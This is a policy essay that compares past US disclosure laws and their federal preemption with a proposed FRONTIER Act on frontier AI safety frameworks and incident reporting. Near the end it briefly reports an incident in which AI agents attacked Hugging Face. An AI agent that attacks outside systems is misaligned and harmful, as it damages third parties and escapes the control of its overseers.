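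Retailers and consumer groups sued. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that the text message option didn't solve the problem Congress had identified, but he left the rule in place while the department reconsidered. The Ninth Circuit went further in October 2025, nine years after Congress displaced Vermont's label. It held that the department had no good basis for exempting highly refined foods, and that the judge should have set aside the rules on scannable codes and text messages.

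In the best study of Vermont's labels, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) surveyed people in Vermont and elsewhere before and after the labels appeared. Contrary to the industry's fears, opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. Shoppers may have felt more in control knowing what they were buying. The study did not measure whether the labels affected health.

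Shoppers read a label in a second or two, so moving the words behind a scannable code removed most of their value. Experts who study frontier frameworks will follow a link, so the equivalent weakness for frontier AI would be a redaction rule so broad that the linked document contains very little. The FRONTIER Act's permission to withhold "risk-prevention mechanisms" comes uncomfortably close to such a rule.

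### Data breaches

California's data breach law took effect in July 2003 and required companies to tell Californians when an unauthorized person had probably obtained their unencrypted personal information. It attracted little notice until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, admitted selling records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians, then to about 110,000 more people after attorneys general from other states demanded the same for their residents.

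It is easy to limit individual notices to one state's residents, so the law protected people in other states only after their own officials objected. Other legislatures responded by copying the law. Most states had a breach notification law by the end of 2007, and Alabama became the fiftieth state to adopt one in 2018.

Congress has considered a general federal law almost every year since 2005. Retailers and banks wanted a law that would replace the state laws, but many state attorneys general opposed replacing them. In 2015, 47 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking that states keep their powers. Congress has passed rules only for particular sectors, such as health care.

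*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a disclosure law with those in states that hadn't yet. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the thefts whose origin was known, so the laws probably reduced identity theft as a whole by around 2% (0.35 × 6.1%).

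The true effect might be larger, because a company that improved its security in response to California's law also protected its customers in Ohio, and comparing the two states would miss that. But many victims never complain to the FTC, and a breach law might change how many do. An effect of a few percent seems believable, since the letters mostly tell people to watch their bank statements.

State breach-notification laws grew stricter as they spread. Legislatures extended them to cover medical and biometric data, required notice to the attorney general, and set deadlines. California, which for two decades had required only notice without unreasonable delay, adopted a 30-day limit that took effect in January 2026. The differences between states add to companies' legal costs. After a national breach, their lawyers have to check where each victim lives and which definition and deadline apply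 there. Some states also excuse a company from giving notice if it judges harm unlikely.

Breach laws are the closest match to the reporting of critical safety incidents, but they differ in two big ways. They cover millions of businesses, most of them small, so the total cost of complying with fifty versions is a much bigger problem than the cost of three versions for ten rich companies. Breach notices also go to the victims, who can freeze their credit the same day, while a frontier incident report goes to an official, whose response determines whether it protects anyone. Most breach laws require notice even if no one has suffered a loss, which makes the frontier laws' injury requirement for stolen model weights look odd.

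### Climate

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, eventually including those of their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change. Both laws cover private and publicly traded companies, several thousand in all.

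The SEC adopted a narrower federal rule in March 2024. It applied only to companies that file with the SEC, left out suppliers' and customers' emissions, and required larger companies to report their own only if investors would consider them important. It didn't expressly override state law, so states could probably still have required more. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court, and it has never taken effect.

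California's laws have survived, with interruptions. The Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered an appeal by business groups, but let SB 253 go ahead. The state's air regulator set August 10, 2026 as the first deadline for emissions figures and said it would not punish companies for incomplete reports made in good faith. The court has since ruled in favour of climate disclosure.

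It is too early for a study of the California reports, but Britain's experience gives a hint of what to expect. Listed companies there have had to publish their emissions in their annual reports since 2013, and Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Much of the data was already public, plant by plant, in a European register. Apparently companies behaved differently once they had to show shareholders a single total, which suggests that the format of a disclosure matters as well as its content.

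If the SEC's climate disclosure rule had barred states from requiring more, its collapse might have left readers with neither federal nor state disclosures. Because California had its own laws, a change of leadership in Washington did not end the duty to disclose. Climate disclosure is a somewhat unfair test of federal rules, though, since the SEC acted without a new statute and a later commission could stop defending the rule.

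### When the federal rule was stronger

The table sets these cases beside the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The numbers of firms are rough.

| Rule | What preceded it | Floor or ceiling | Compared with the strictest state rule | Who must disclose | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities, 1933–34 | Stock market crash | Floor until 1996 | Stronger on public disclosure | Hundreds of listed companies at first | Investors |
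| Workplace chemicals, 1983 | State laws and industry demand | Ceiling in about half the states | Wider reach, weaker on some points | Hundreds of thousands of workplaces | Workers |
| Community chemicals, 1986 | Bhopal | Floor | Stronger than most | About 20,000 plants | Neighbours, press, investors |
| Modified food, 2016 | Vermont's law and industry demand | Ceiling | Weaker | Thousands of food companies | Shoppers |
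| Data breaches | No general federal law | – | – | Millions of businesses | Victims |
| Climate, 2024 | Investor demand | Probably a floor | Weaker, then abandoned | Thousands of companies | Investors |
| FRONTIER Act | State laws and industry demand | Ceiling | Stronger on most points for the largest developers | Perhaps ten companies | Researchers, officials, rivals |

Congress wrote its strongest disclosure laws after disasters, and both times it left state law in place. When industry asked for a federal rule mainly to escape state ones, it got a rule that states could not exceed, which is what carmakers had hoped for with emissions. This pattern makes sense because after a disaster the public wants more rules and few legislators want to be seen removing any. But there are only a handful of cases, and some could be explained differently. In 1933, for example, Congress may have preserved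 state law because it took a much narrower view of federal power then.

An agency's age seems to matter less than what it has to enforce and whether it is willing to enforce it. The SEC, which didn't exist when Congress passed the 1933 Act, became the most effective enforcer in the group, while the Department of Agriculture, which had existed since 1862, produced the weakest rule. This is mildly encouraging for a new office in the Commerce Department, if Congress funds it.

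Frontier AI had its alarming event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have died, and the FRONTIER Act's ceiling was already in the draft released in June. The bill's origins therefore look more like the food label's than the chemical inventory's. But unlike the food law, the bill would require more of the largest companies it covers than any state does.

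The workplace rule of 1983 is the nearest precedent, because it too combined a broad federal duty with the loss of some stricter state ones. Its main advantage was that it gave factory workers in states without right-to-know laws the labels, data sheets and training that New Jersey's law could not give them. A federal frontier law would expand access much less, since a reader in Texas can already open the framework that California makes a developer publish. Its benefits would have to come from stronger duties and better enforcement and, for state officials outside the three states, from access to the confidential reports.
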